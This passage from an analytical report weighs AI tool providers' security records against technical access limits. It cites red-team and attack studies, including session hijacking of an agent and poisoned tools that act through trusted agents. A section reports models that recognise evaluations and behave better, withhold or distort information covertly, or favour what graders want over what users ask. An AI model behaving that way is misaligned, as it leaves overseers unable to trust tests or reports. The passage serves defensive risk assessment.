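Real attempts aren't independent, because skilled attackers learn from failure, which makes success more likely than these odds suggest, and unskilled ones repeat ideas that have already failed. But the table still shows why a provider's statement that testers "found no successful attacks" means little without the number of attempts. Even the weakest model in the competition would often have had a clean report after ten attempts.

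The time testers spend analyzing flaws matters, as well as the number of attacks they try. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the testers found two new flaws, which they first thought attackers couldn't use because of the product's other protections. After more analysis, they combined the flaws with another kind of attack and could take over the agent's session about half the time. If they had stopped a little earlier, they could have reported in good faith that both flaws were harmless.

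Few providers state how strong their tests are, but Anthropic has published one comparison. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an automatic red-teaming system that finds at least as much as the hundreds of people in the company's bug bounty combined. Anthropic says it reached this goal in October 2026, after comparing the system with bounties on its filters against biological weapons. If the comparison is fair, a clean result from the system is about as informative as one from all the bounty participants together. But Anthropic made the comparison itself and covered only one kind of safeguard, so the result may not apply to poisoned tools.

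### Models that recognise a test

A model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and may then behave better than it otherwise would. Its record would then understate the risk, as a dormant tool's does, even if nobody had planted anything.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, measured how often models deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to a task (*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). They then trained two OpenAI models to consult rules against such behaviour before acting. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI warns that the models may also have become better at recognising an evaluation. Part of the improvement could therefore disappear in ordinary use, and the test scores can't show how much.

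Newer models raise the same concern. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that its joint work with OpenAI has shown that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. The same work found that, as training goes on, models can increasingly favour what a grader seems to want over what the user asked for. Such a model would do especially well in any evaluation that resembled its training. According to an AI-written summary on PulseAugur, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, raised a similar doubt when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers.

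Evaluators can reduce the problem by examining what a model did outside of tests. Apollo Research plans to do this at OpenAI by looking for signs that models worked against their developers during normal internal use. Records of normal use contain fewer dangerous situations than a designed test, so evaluators need many records.

A remote tool can detect a test more easily than a model can, because its server can log where each request comes from. If the lookup company were malicious, it could give correct answers to a security firm's computers and altered ones to customers. The office would learn more by testing the tool unannounced through an ordinary customer account. Dragos caught the compromised model hosts similarly, using prompts that looked like any other customer's.

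### Who reports the results

Even a thorough test is of limited use if the provider controls what outsiders learn about it. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate of just under a doubling and describing a higher figure as plausible. METR, which read the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The public wording wasn't false, but readers learned how close the estimate was to a doubling only because an outsider had seen the private version.

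Outsiders also find faults that insiders miss. In summer 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the system that monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses in three weeks. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, though the evaluators haven't checked. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI and a broad summary for the public, which OpenAI could redact. The evaluators were not free to reveal whether it had.

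Evaluators' freedom to publish varies a good deal between assessments. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before METR published it. METR has much more freedom under the arrangement Anthropic announced in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't make all its safety information public, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and conclusions. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR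 may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

Redactions may remove a lot even when the evaluator can disclose them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details were commercially sensitive and would have helped other developers go faster. He also says this assessment was separate from the new arrangement for embedded evaluators. His reasons seem plausible, but readers still have to rely on METR's reputation instead of Anthropic's.

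In November 2026 OpenAI named four outside groups that would work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the same procedures for all four, but each group has its own task and limits. The table draws on OpenAI's terms as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
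|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, over four months | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | The scope is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
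| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions, so readers can at least see what remains unconfirmed.

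Critics compare these terms with a September promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to staff beyond the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. The critics are right that assessors get less access than employees, but it is still more than almost any provider of a tool or skill offers.

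Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can approve the members of many of the teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but experts quoted by NDTV have the same worry about both companies because each chooses its own evaluators. Payment seems to be a smaller problem for METR, which says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no money for its assessments, although companies give it access to their models.

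Evaluators don't need permission to test a model that anyone can download and run. In its list of past assessments, the ones METR carried out without company involvement were all of such models, from DeepSeek and Qwen. Similarly, anyone can test a local package the office uses and publish the results, but the provider of a remote lookup service can set conditions for testers who want to see its systems.

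None of these assessments would settle whether the office's contracts are safe with a model provider. They mostly cover how models behave and how well the company monitors them, not how it protects customers' data.

### What makes a clean result informative

Before giving much weight to the lookup company's four clean years, the office should find out six things about the tests.

| Feature | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
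|---|---|---|
| Effort | A one-day automatic scan | Several weeks of work by skilled testers, with the number of attempts stated |
| Adaptation | A fixed list of known attacks | Testers who know the defences and revise their attacks |
| Independence | A summary written by the company | A report that the testers can publish without approval, with every redaction marked |
| Coverage | The search function alone | The search function, release system, staff accounts and hosting |
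| Publication of failures | An announcement after each clean test | A list of all tests, including those that found something and what the company then fixed |
| Exact version | "Our lookup tool" | A numbered release or, for a remote server, the dates of the test and of every later change |

The last of these is easy to provide. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) names the two drafts it read, dated 11 February and 3 March, and promises to update the review if changes in the published version affect its opinions. A tool provider could do the same for each release. It could also state who carried out a test, what they examined and whether the provider could block the results. A company may have good reasons to keep these details secret, but the office then has little basis for trusting the test.

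Strength in one feature can't make up for a gap in another. Months of expert attacks on the search function would have revealed nothing about an unpinned scanner like LiteLLM's. The features also make a spotless record harder to keep. The office might be safer with a company that hired determined testers, let them look everywhere and published what they found, even though that company would probably have a longer list of known flaws than a competitor that did none of this.

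## Studies of whether past security predicts later security

Security engineers have long argued about whether a long list of known flaws should count against a product. In March 2006, someone on the mailing list Bugtraq joked about the security of Sendmail, an email program with a long history of flaws. Christey (2006), in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, objected that a product's past bugs are a poor guide to its current security. He suggested asking who had audited the software, how thoroughly, and how complicated its latest flaws were. Sendmail's recent flaws were hard to spot, which suggests that testers had already found the easy ones.

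Cowan (2006) replied eight days later that past performance is a very good predictor. In his view, a product's security changes only when something disturbs it, such as a developer learning about security or a new maintainer taking over, and even then only gradually. That seems reasonable for honest developers, but an attacker who takes over a release system, as happened at LiteLLM, can change a tool's security in minutes.

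Several studies have tested parts of this argument. They cover operating systems, software packages, company networks and websites, so they apply only partly to AI tools.

### Old code and new code

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter traced each of 140 flaws reported in OpenBSD between May 1998 and November 2005 to the version that introduced it. They could then study flaws in the code that was already there in 1998 separately from flaws in later additions.

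People reported 58 flaws in this original code during the first half of the period and 28 during the second. According to a statistical model of the reports, the rate fell from one every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, by which time people had found about two-thirds of the original flaws. If so, roughly 40 remained after seven and a half years of work by unusually careful developers. Half of the reported flaws took more than 2.6 years to come to light.

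In an earlier paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a piece of software at a constant rate for years. Ozment and Schechter note that he found no convincing decline in three of the four operating systems he examined, but his database didn't reliably show when a flaw had entered the software. They had better dates, but only for OpenBSD. They chose it because if even its security hadn't improved, other systems' probably hadn't either. The improvement they found is therefore weak evidence about projects that take less care.

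*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extends the OpenBSD study to 2020 and adds data on 1,630 flaws in the Firefox browser. In both products, the number of known flaws per line of code fell over the years. The number per line of new code went up and down without a clear trend, so the developers weren't necessarily writing safer code. Part of the overall fall may also be because people have had less time to find the flaws in recent versions. Half of the OpenBSD flaws lasted more than 477 days before they were fixed.

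For the office, then, the age of the code matters more than the age of the company. The lookup company's four clean years are evidence about the code that has stayed the same throughout. At least 61% of the code in the last OpenBSD version that Ozment and Schechter studied had not changed since 1998. An AI tool that its provider rewrites every few months would have much less old code. These studies cover only accidental flaws, not dishonest providers or stolen publishing keys.

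### The quiet months after a release

New software often has a clean record because nobody has studied it yet. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei and colleagues examined 700 releases of 38 widely used products, including Windows, Firefox and several server programs. They measured how long it took for someone to publish the first exploitable flaw in each release, and how much longer it took for the second.

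The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days. In 62% of releases, the wait for the first flaw was longer than the gap between the first and second. If people found flaws at a constant rate from the day of release, this would happen about half the time, so the effect is modest. It is also less certain than a sample of 700 suggests, because successive versions of a product share many of their flaws.

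Of the first flaws, 77% also affected earlier versions but had gone unreported. Clark and colleagues conclude that the length of the quiet period depends mainly on how familiar attackers are with the software, and much less on its quality. Flaws in newly written code took longer to be found than flaws in reused code, which fits this explanation.

About a fifth of the first flaws were already public when the developers shipped the new version, so those releases had no quiet period. When these releases are included, the median wait falls to 83 days, and the first wait is typically no longer than the second.

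A new AI tool with three clean months may therefore still be in its quiet period, and a major update can start another one. The 110-day figure comes from software released by 2007, when people had to read the code themselves. Attackers who use AI agents to study a tool may need much less time. The office should still wait before installing a new tool, since waiting gives others a chance to find problems, but it shouldn't take those clean months as a sign that the tool is secure.

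### Scores for good security practice

The office could look at how a provider works instead of how many flaws people have found. OpenSSF Scorecard, a free program from the Open Source Security Foundation, does this automatically for projects on GitHub. It runs 18 checks, including whether a second person reviews each change and whether the project pins exact versions of the software it depends on. It scores each check from 0 to 10 and combines the scores in a weighted average.

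In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) compared these totals with the number of reported flaws in 2,422 npm and PyPI packages. They expected packages with better practices to have fewer flaws, but each extra point was associated with about half a flaw more. The relationship was weak, since the score explained only 4% of the variation between packages. Every package in the sample had at least one reported flaw, so the study can't show whether good practice helps a project avoid reported flaws entirely.

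A much larger study, *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), found that npm packages with higher scores had fewer known but unfixed flaws, as expected. It covered 146,951 packages and accounted for each package's downloads, age, size, number of contributors and number of dependencies.

The two results may not conflict, because the studies counted different things. If testers find ten flaws in a package and its developers fix them all, the package has ten reported flaws and no open ones, so it looks bad in the first study and good in the second. Open flaws matter more to the office, since an attacker can still use them.

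The larger study may exaggerate the benefit of good practice. One of Scorecard's 18 checks is whether a project has unfixed flaws, so open flaws themselves lower a package's score. Zahan and Williams also examined individual practices without that check. In matched packages, active maintenance, pinned dependencies and restrictions on who can change the main code were associated with fewer open flaws, but code review was associated with more. Perhaps projects that review their code attract more people who look for flaws.

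Neither study measured a project's practices first and its flaws later, so neither directly tests whether practices predict flaws. The studies also didn't count takeovers or malicious releases. Scorecard could still help with takeovers, because it checks for dangerous patterns in automated GitHub jobs, including the kind of mistake that let an attacker into Nx. Anyone can run it on an AI tool whose code is public on GitHub, but the office can't run it on the lookup tool if that tool is a remote server with private code.

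### Why well-tested products have more known flaws

All the studies so far share a problem. They count the flaws that people have found, which depends on how hard people looked:

known flaws = flaws present × share that someone has found.

Suppose a popular tool and an obscure one each start with 20 serious flaws. Testers find 15 in the popular tool and one in the obscure tool, and the providers fix those flaws. The popular tool now has the worse history but only five flaws left, while the obscure tool has 19. A buyer who chose the tool with fewer known past flaws would get the more dangerous one.

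Clark and colleagues describe a comparison in which Windows Vista had 66 flaws in its first year, while the older Windows XP had 119. Microsoft had introduced a new security process for Vista, and the comparison seemed to show that it worked, but XP had been on sale for six years by then and had only 28 known flaws in its own first year. The counts can't show whether Vista was less secure than XP or people were simply searching harder by the time Vista came out.

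Popularity probably explains much of the surprising result in the smaller Scorecard study. The average package in that sample had 72 million downloads in a year, and Zahan and colleagues suggest that packages with more users get more testing and more attacks. Firefox had almost ten times as many known flaws per line of code as OpenBSD, but Shi and colleagues warn that attackers and researchers are more interested in Firefox.

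A fall in the number of reports is ambiguous when search effort is unknown. Ozment and Schechter had no data on how many people were searching OpenBSD for flaws, how long they spent or how skilled they were, so the drop from 58 reports to 28 could mean that few flaws were left or that people had lost interest in the old code.

Researchers often adjust for downloads, as Zahan and Williams did. This helps, but downloads are only a rough measure of testing effort, and people can inflate them. A package that thousands of other programs install automatically may have millions of downloads without anyone having read its code. Recording the effort itself, such as the hours testers spent on each version, would be better.

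Until such records exist, a spotless history is good evidence only if the lookup company can show that someone competent tried to spoil it.

### Forecasting break-ins at companies

Outsiders can also get some evidence of how well a provider is run from its network. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues used such evidence to forecast which organisations would suffer a security incident. They looked for five signs of poor management, such as websites with certificates that browsers don't trust and mail servers that forward messages for anyone. They also checked how often addresses in each organisation's network appeared on public lists of computers that send spam, host phishing pages or scan other networks.

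This gave 258 measurements for each organisation. The study trained a program on the earlier half of more than 1,000 reported incidents from 2013 and 2014, then tested it on the later half. The measurements came before the incidents, so this tested whether the program could predict them. It flagged 90% of the organisations that later had an incident and 10% of those with no reported incident. It did about as well when forecasting up to a year ahead.

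Most of the flagged organisations would still have no incident, because incidents are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 organisations will have one in the coming year.

| | Later has an incident | Has no incident | Chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| Not flagged | 10 | 89,910 | 0.01% |

A flagged organisation is about 80 times as likely to have an incident as an unflagged one, yet more than 99% of flagged organisations have none. A forecast like this could help the office choose between two lookup companies, but it would be weak grounds for accusing either of poor security.

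When the program used only one group of measurements, the most useful group was the one that described how each network's bad behaviour changed over time. Within that group, the length and frequency of bad periods mattered more than their severity. Organisations that cleaned up slowly were more likely to have an incident later. Liu and colleagues suggest that people and procedures are a better basis for forecasts than threats because they change more slowly. Cline went 39 days without acting on a report of a serious flaw, which would be the same kind of warning sign.

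The accuracy may be somewhat inflated, because the program may partly have learned to recognise organisations large enough to make the news. The victims were organisations whose incidents had become public, while the others were picked at random from almost three million owners of internet addresses. Two of the authors also listed the company QuadMetrics as an affiliation, and the paper proposes using the forecasts to choose suppliers and set the terms of insurance. Someone without a commercial interest should repeat the study.

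The method suits a company that runs its own servers better than a student who publishes a skill on GitHub and has no network to measure. Many of the incidents were also website attacks, which differ from the theft of a publishing key. Still, this is the best evidence among these studies that a provider's past behaviour can predict whether attackers will get in.

### Seals that attracted untrustworthy sites

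A certificate or seal is supposed to save customers from having to check a provider themselves. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from a company called TRUSTe. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman checked more than 500,000 popular websites against SiteAdvisor's safety ratings. Of the sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The difference remained after he accounted for the sites' popularity and, roughly, their type.

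In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman blames the weak checks behind the seal. Adverse selection means that an offer mainly attracts the people it should keep out. Dubious sites have more reason to apply for a seal than well-known honest shops, which customers already trust. If the certifier approves most applicants, the sites with the seal will be less trustworthy, as a group, than the average site.

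TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding, saying that 12% of applicants fail to earn certification and that every certified site has to change something before it receives the seal. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's finding, since a check can reject 12% of applicants and still pass most of the bad ones. A better defence is that the seal covers how sites use personal information, so a site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still be unsafe in other ways, though visitors who saw the seal might not know that. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

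A made-up example shows how strict the check behind a seal has to be. Of 1,000 AI tool providers, 50 are malicious. A fifth of the 950 honest providers apply for the seal, and all 190 get it. Malicious providers want it more, so 30 of the 50 apply.

| Malicious applicants that the check rejects | Malicious share of tools with the seal | Malicious share of tools without it |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12% | 3% |
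| Two-thirds | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 1.6% | 5.8% |

Malicious providers are three times as likely to apply for the seal, so the check has to reject two-thirds of them before a tool with the seal is no more likely to be malicious than one without it. If the check rejects fewer, the office would do better to pick a tool without the seal, but if it rejects 90%, the seal is useful.

The same reasoning applies to a clean evaluation that a provider pays for. A test can catch careless developers and crude attacks, but not a tool whose attack stays dormant until after approval. If the people who build such tools are also the most eager to get a clean report, the report would be a slight warning sign of a dormant attack, though still reassuring about ordinary flaws. Probably nobody knows how eager they are, but the xz attacker's two years of useful work suggest that some will go to a lot of trouble to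 look trustworthy.

Edelman's result shows that a certificate can be a sign of higher risk, so the office should ask how many applicants fail and whether the check covers the danger it is worried about. The result doesn't show that today's certificates are harmful, since websites in 2006 differ greatly from AI tools and a SOC 2 audit involves more work than checking a privacy policy.

### Whether the same AI providers keep doing well

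Public red-teaming competitions partly correct for uneven scrutiny. Anyone who signs up can attack a set of models under the same rules, so every model faces many determined attackers. Entrants may still concentrate on models they expect to beat, so the success rate per attempt is more informative than the number of successful attacks.

In the 2026 competition with 13 models, the gap between the weakest and strongest models was much too large to be luck. But one competition ranks models at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the same companies will lead next year with different models.

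To find out whether past security predicts later security, researchers would have to compare rankings from at least two competitions, with enough providers in both. With four providers, there are 24 possible orders, so even an exact repeat would happen by luck about 4% of the time. With five, there are 120 orders, and a second ranking that matched the first or differed only by one swap between neighbours would also happen by luck about 4% of the time. Entering several models from each company doesn't help much, because a company probably trains them in similar ways.

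A fair comparison would also need fresh attacks each time, because a provider might have trained its newer model on the old ones.

For now, the evidence on successive models comes from laboratory benchmarks, such as the one in which Anthropic's models improved and Mistral's got worse.

### A study of AI tool providers

None of the studies above followed AI tool providers over time. A study that did could begin by copying every listing in several registries on one day. For each tool, the researchers would record which adversarial evaluations it had passed, who had carried them out, how long people had used it and how its provider had handled earlier reports. They would finalize these records before learning which tools did harm, so that hindsight couldn't influence how they judged a provider's history.

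Over the next year, the researchers would check every tool equally hard, whether or not anyone had complained about it. For local packages, they would compare each new release with the one before. For remote tools, they would send canary tokens from ordinary customer accounts. For skills, they would also revisit any outside pages that the instructions mention. This would keep popular tools from looking worse just because more people were watching them.

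Some details would make a large difference to the result:

- Deleted tools have to stay in the count, because harmful tools often disappear.
- A sale has to start a new record, because the new owner didn't earn the old one.
- The researchers have to separate dishonest providers, takeovers and accidental flaws, because a clean record may predict one of these and not the others.

Such a study would be expensive because, in the earlier example with a low base rate, it would need about 49,000 tools in each group. A cheaper design works backwards from known cases. Researchers could take 200 tools that did serious harm and match each with four harmless tools of similar age, number of users and level of access. They would then compare the tools' records from just before the harm.

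Suppose 20% of the harmless tools had a clean record at that point, but only 10% of the harmful ones did. The odds of harm would then be less than half as high for tools with a clean record as for the others, and 1,000 tools would be enough to detect that difference. But, as with case reports, the 200 cases would include only harm that someone had noticed. Registries could make both designs easier by keeping dated copies of old listings, including deleted ones.

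## How much a record should count beside technical limits

Until someone does such a study, the office won't know how much a clean record lowers the risk. It can still limit what a tool can reach, so that relying on a misleading record does less damage. People disagree about whether to loosen those limits for providers with good records.

### Letting a good record earn wider access

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), proposes giving trusted agents more freedom. The paper is about agents that hand tasks to other agents, but the same reasoning could apply to tools. It defines reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history, and trust as a private threshold that each customer sets for a particular task. Under its "graduated authority", a less trusted agent faces caps on its transactions and mandatory oversight, while one with a high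 reputation works with minimal intervention.

Under the proposal, a good reputation earns an agent standing permissions only for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks, the agent gets access only for the duration of the task and may need a human's approval. The paper also warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only easy work. Under these rules, a well-regarded lookup tool could search the contract library freely but would need fresh permission to change a contract.

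The best case for this approach starts with employees' limited attention. If they have to approve every search, they will soon stop reading the requests, so it makes sense to save it for unfamiliar providers. Wider access also gives a provider something to lose, much as future profit does in Klein and Leffler's model. And some tools can't work with narrow access. A hosted model has to read the contracts it summarises, so the office can do little to protect them except choose the model's provider carefully.

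The weakness is that whoever steals or buys a good reputation also gets the access that comes with it.

### Treating every tool as untrusted

The NSA advises users of MCP never to trust a tool's output implicitly, even after vetting the tool. One reason is that an approved server can often change what it does, or which data it uses, without triggering a new review.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes how an attack could happen. A company gives its purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

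A limit on access works even if nobody can predict which tool will fail. It also protects against dishonest providers, stolen accounts and text planted in a contract, while a provider's record helps predict only some of these. The case for limits gets stronger as the office adds tools. If it uses 20 tools and each has a 1.1% yearly chance of turning harmful, there is about a 20% chance that at least one will do so within a year.

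But literally distrusting every tool would be unworkable, because an employee who checked every renewal date against the original contract wouldn't need the lookup tool. Treating all providers alike would also discard useful information, since even one competent check can screen out many malicious tools. The NSA doesn't call for either, and tells organisations to choose actively maintained projects where possible.

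### Using the record to decide on admission

A middle view is that a provider's record should determine whether to admit a tool, and the task should determine what the tool can access. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, partly separates these decisions in its catalogue of MCP servers. Labels distinguish official, verified servers from community ones. The catalogue also ties each local server to one exact revision of its code, apparently regardless of who published it.

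This seems the most sensible of the three positions. When the office chooses a tool, it can use records to identify providers who were malicious or careless from the start. Records are much less useful for predicting a later takeover, which is when limits on access matter most.

The middle view needs adjusting because some tasks require wide access. A tool that sees only supplier names might need one competent check, while an assistant that reads everyone's email should face a much stricter test. A weak record therefore disqualifies a provider from sensitive work, but even an excellent one doesn't justify giving a tool access that its task doesn't need.

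### An established provider against a newcomer

A simple formula shows how the record and the limits combine:

yearly expected loss = chance the tool turns harmful × chance the attack works × loss within reach.

Suppose the office is choosing between an established lookup provider and a newcomer. All the figures are invented. The established provider has a 1.1% chance of turning harmful and the newcomer has a 3% chance, roughly as in the earlier example with tested and untested tools. Half of all attacks succeed. A harmful tool could cost the office $500,000 if it has wide access to contracts, files and email, or $20,000 if it has narrow access to supplier names and renewal dates.

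| Provider | Access | Chance of turning harmful | Loss within reach | Yearly expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | Wide | 1.1% | $500,000 | $2,750 |
| Established | Narrow | 1.1% | $20,000 | $110 |
| Newcomer | Wide | 3% | $500,000 | $7,500 |
| Newcomer | Narrow | 3% | $20,000 | $300 |

The newcomer with narrow access is about nine times safer than the established provider with wide access. The newcomer could cause only 1/25 as much loss, so it remains safer unless it is more than 25 times as likely to turn harmful, which would mean a yearly chance above 27.5%.

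The newcomer loses this advantage if its access is wider than it looks. Suppose its server received the full text of each contract, raising the possible loss to $200,000. Its expected loss would then be $3,000, slightly more than the established provider's $2,750.

The record matters more when access is wide. Choosing the established provider reduces the expected loss by $190 a year with narrow access and by $4,750 with wide access. Suppose that wide access would also save $5,000 a year in staff time. That is more than the $2,640 it adds to the expected loss with the established provider, but less than the $7,200 it adds with the newcomer. In this case a good record justifies wider access, as Tomašev and colleagues' approach would suggest. But the conclusion depends on figures that nobody knows precisely. If the possible loss were $1.2 million, wide access would add about $6,500 even with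 the established provider, and the office should refuse it to both.

An average also doesn't show how bad the worst year could be. Here, an expected loss of $2,750 means a 0.55% chance of losing $500,000, which could close a small business that can afford to lose $2,750. The office might therefore cap how much it could lose through any one tool, even when wider access would be worth more on average.

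### What the main limits do

Some technical limits make a harmful version less likely to reach the office. Others make an attack less likely to work, or reduce what it can reach.

| Limit | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Stops installed files from changing unnoticed | Someone has to approve each security fix |
| Waiting before updates | Avoids harmful releases that others discover quickly | Known flaws stay open longer |
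| Provenance attestations | Expose releases made outside the provider's build system | Requiring them rules out projects that don't publish them |
| Least privilege | Removes access the task doesn't need | Set-up work, and tasks that fail for lack of access |
| Isolation | Keeps a tool's code away from other files and addresses | Some tools stop working |
| Approval of consequential actions | Can stop unwanted payments, deletions and messages | Interruptions, and people who approve without reading |
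| Planted test credentials | Reveal some thefts | Someone has to watch for alerts |
| Quick revocation | Cuts off a harmful tool or stolen key | False alarms interrupt work |

### Pinning, and how long to wait for an update

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, recommends in *Software Supply Chain Attacks & Dependency Tampering* pinning exact versions and installing them from an internal store of approved copies. Pinning spared customers who ran LiteLLM's official image, but it also preserves any flaw or hidden attack in the pinned version. The NSA prefers local servers for private data because they reduce leaks. Unlike remote servers, they also let the office pin their code.

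Requiring attestations as well would block releases made with a stolen publishing token, but not releases from a build system that an attacker has tampered with, as happened at TanStack.

Waiting before installing an update gives other people time to find problems in it. In the six case reports, a one-day wait would probably have avoided four of the harmful releases, and a two-week wait would have avoided a fifth, postmark-mcp. Neither would have avoided the altered Paperclip skills, which went unnoticed for three weeks. These figures probably make waiting look better than it is, since they leave out attacks that nobody noticed. Waiting also works less well if everyone does it, because fewer users would notice a bad release early, although scanners and researchers can still examine it without installing it for real use.

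Delaying updates also delays security fixes. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of publishing a harmful update, and people discover such updates about as quickly as they did in the six cases. Suppose also that the provider issues four security fixes a year, and each day without a fix adds a 0.02% chance of a break-in. Apart from the discovery times, these numbers are again invented.

| Wait before every update | Yearly risk from a harmful update | Yearly risk from missing fixes | Total |
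|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | 0% | 1.00% |
| 1 day | 0.33% | 0.08% | 0.41% |
| 14 days | 0.17% | 1.12% | 1.29% |
| 30 days | 0% | 2.40% | 2.40% |

Waiting one day to install updates removes most of the risk from harmful updates and adds little risk from delayed fixes. Waiting two weeks is worse than not waiting at all. The best delay depends on the flaw being fixed, and if attackers are already exploiting it, even one day may be too long.

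The office could install security fixes at once and delay other updates, but an attacker could label a harmful release as an urgent fix. Before skipping the wait, someone should confirm that an independent source, such as a public vulnerability database, describes the flaw and names the fixed version.

### Least privilege and isolation

The NSA describes an MCP server for GitHub that received blanket permission to act for its user. A malicious or compromised tool could then read private code and publish it in a public project. Limiting the server to a single project would have kept the other private projects out of reach.

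Tomašev and colleagues suggest limiting an agent's permissions to particular operations, such as reading certain rows of a database without changing them. If an agent passes part of its task to another agent, it should pass on only the permissions that part requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there. The office could use one agent to search contracts and another to send email, with a person reviewing what passes between them.

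Written permissions can miss indirect access, such as the storage that Cline's jobs shared.

Isolation runs a tool's code separately, with its own limits. The NSA recommends doing this with the operating system's built-in security features, such as AppArmor on Linux or AppContainers on Windows, along with a filter that allows outgoing connections only to approved addresses. Such a filter would probably have blocked the Paperclip skills' download from the attacker's server. It might not have caught postmark-mcp, whose blind copies presumably left through the same email service as the genuine messages. It also wouldn't stop a malicious provider from keeping data that the office sends to the provider's approved address.

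Neither the NSA nor OWASP measures how much these limits reduce attacks. The closest evidence is an accidental result in Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment, where attacks succeeded less than a fifth as often as usual against AG2, the framework that rarely completed outgoing calls. This suggests that blocking outgoing calls can prevent many attacks, but AG2 may also have blocked useful calls, which the experiment didn't measure.

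### Approval by a person

Approval is best suited to actions that are hard to undo. Tomašev and colleagues include sending an external email and deleting a database among these, while drafting an email is easy to reverse. They warn that people who receive too many requests develop alarm fatigue and approve them by habit. The office might therefore ask for approval when a payment goes to a new bank account, but not when the assistant looks up a date.

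The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest requiring several agents to agree on decisions with moderate stakes, and adding a human when the stakes are high. Requiring agreement protects less if the agents all run the same model, because the same planted text may fool all of them.

Shi and colleagues apply two thresholds to their ratio of trust to risk. The system acts alone above the higher threshold, asks the user between the two, and refuses below the lower one. With thresholds of 1 and 1.5, the office's agent would open a contract without asking when the ratio was 2, ask at 1.2, and refuse at 0.7. This would reduce interruptions, but only if the system can estimate trust well.

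An approval helps only if the person can see what is wrong. An employee who sees the recipient, the attachments and the changed account number may notice a problem that would not be clear from a request to "send the payment update". In Microsoft's example of the stolen invoices, the agent hid the data in a routine check with an approved service, so a rule that required approval only for payments and emails would not have triggered a request.

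### Finding a theft and cutting off access

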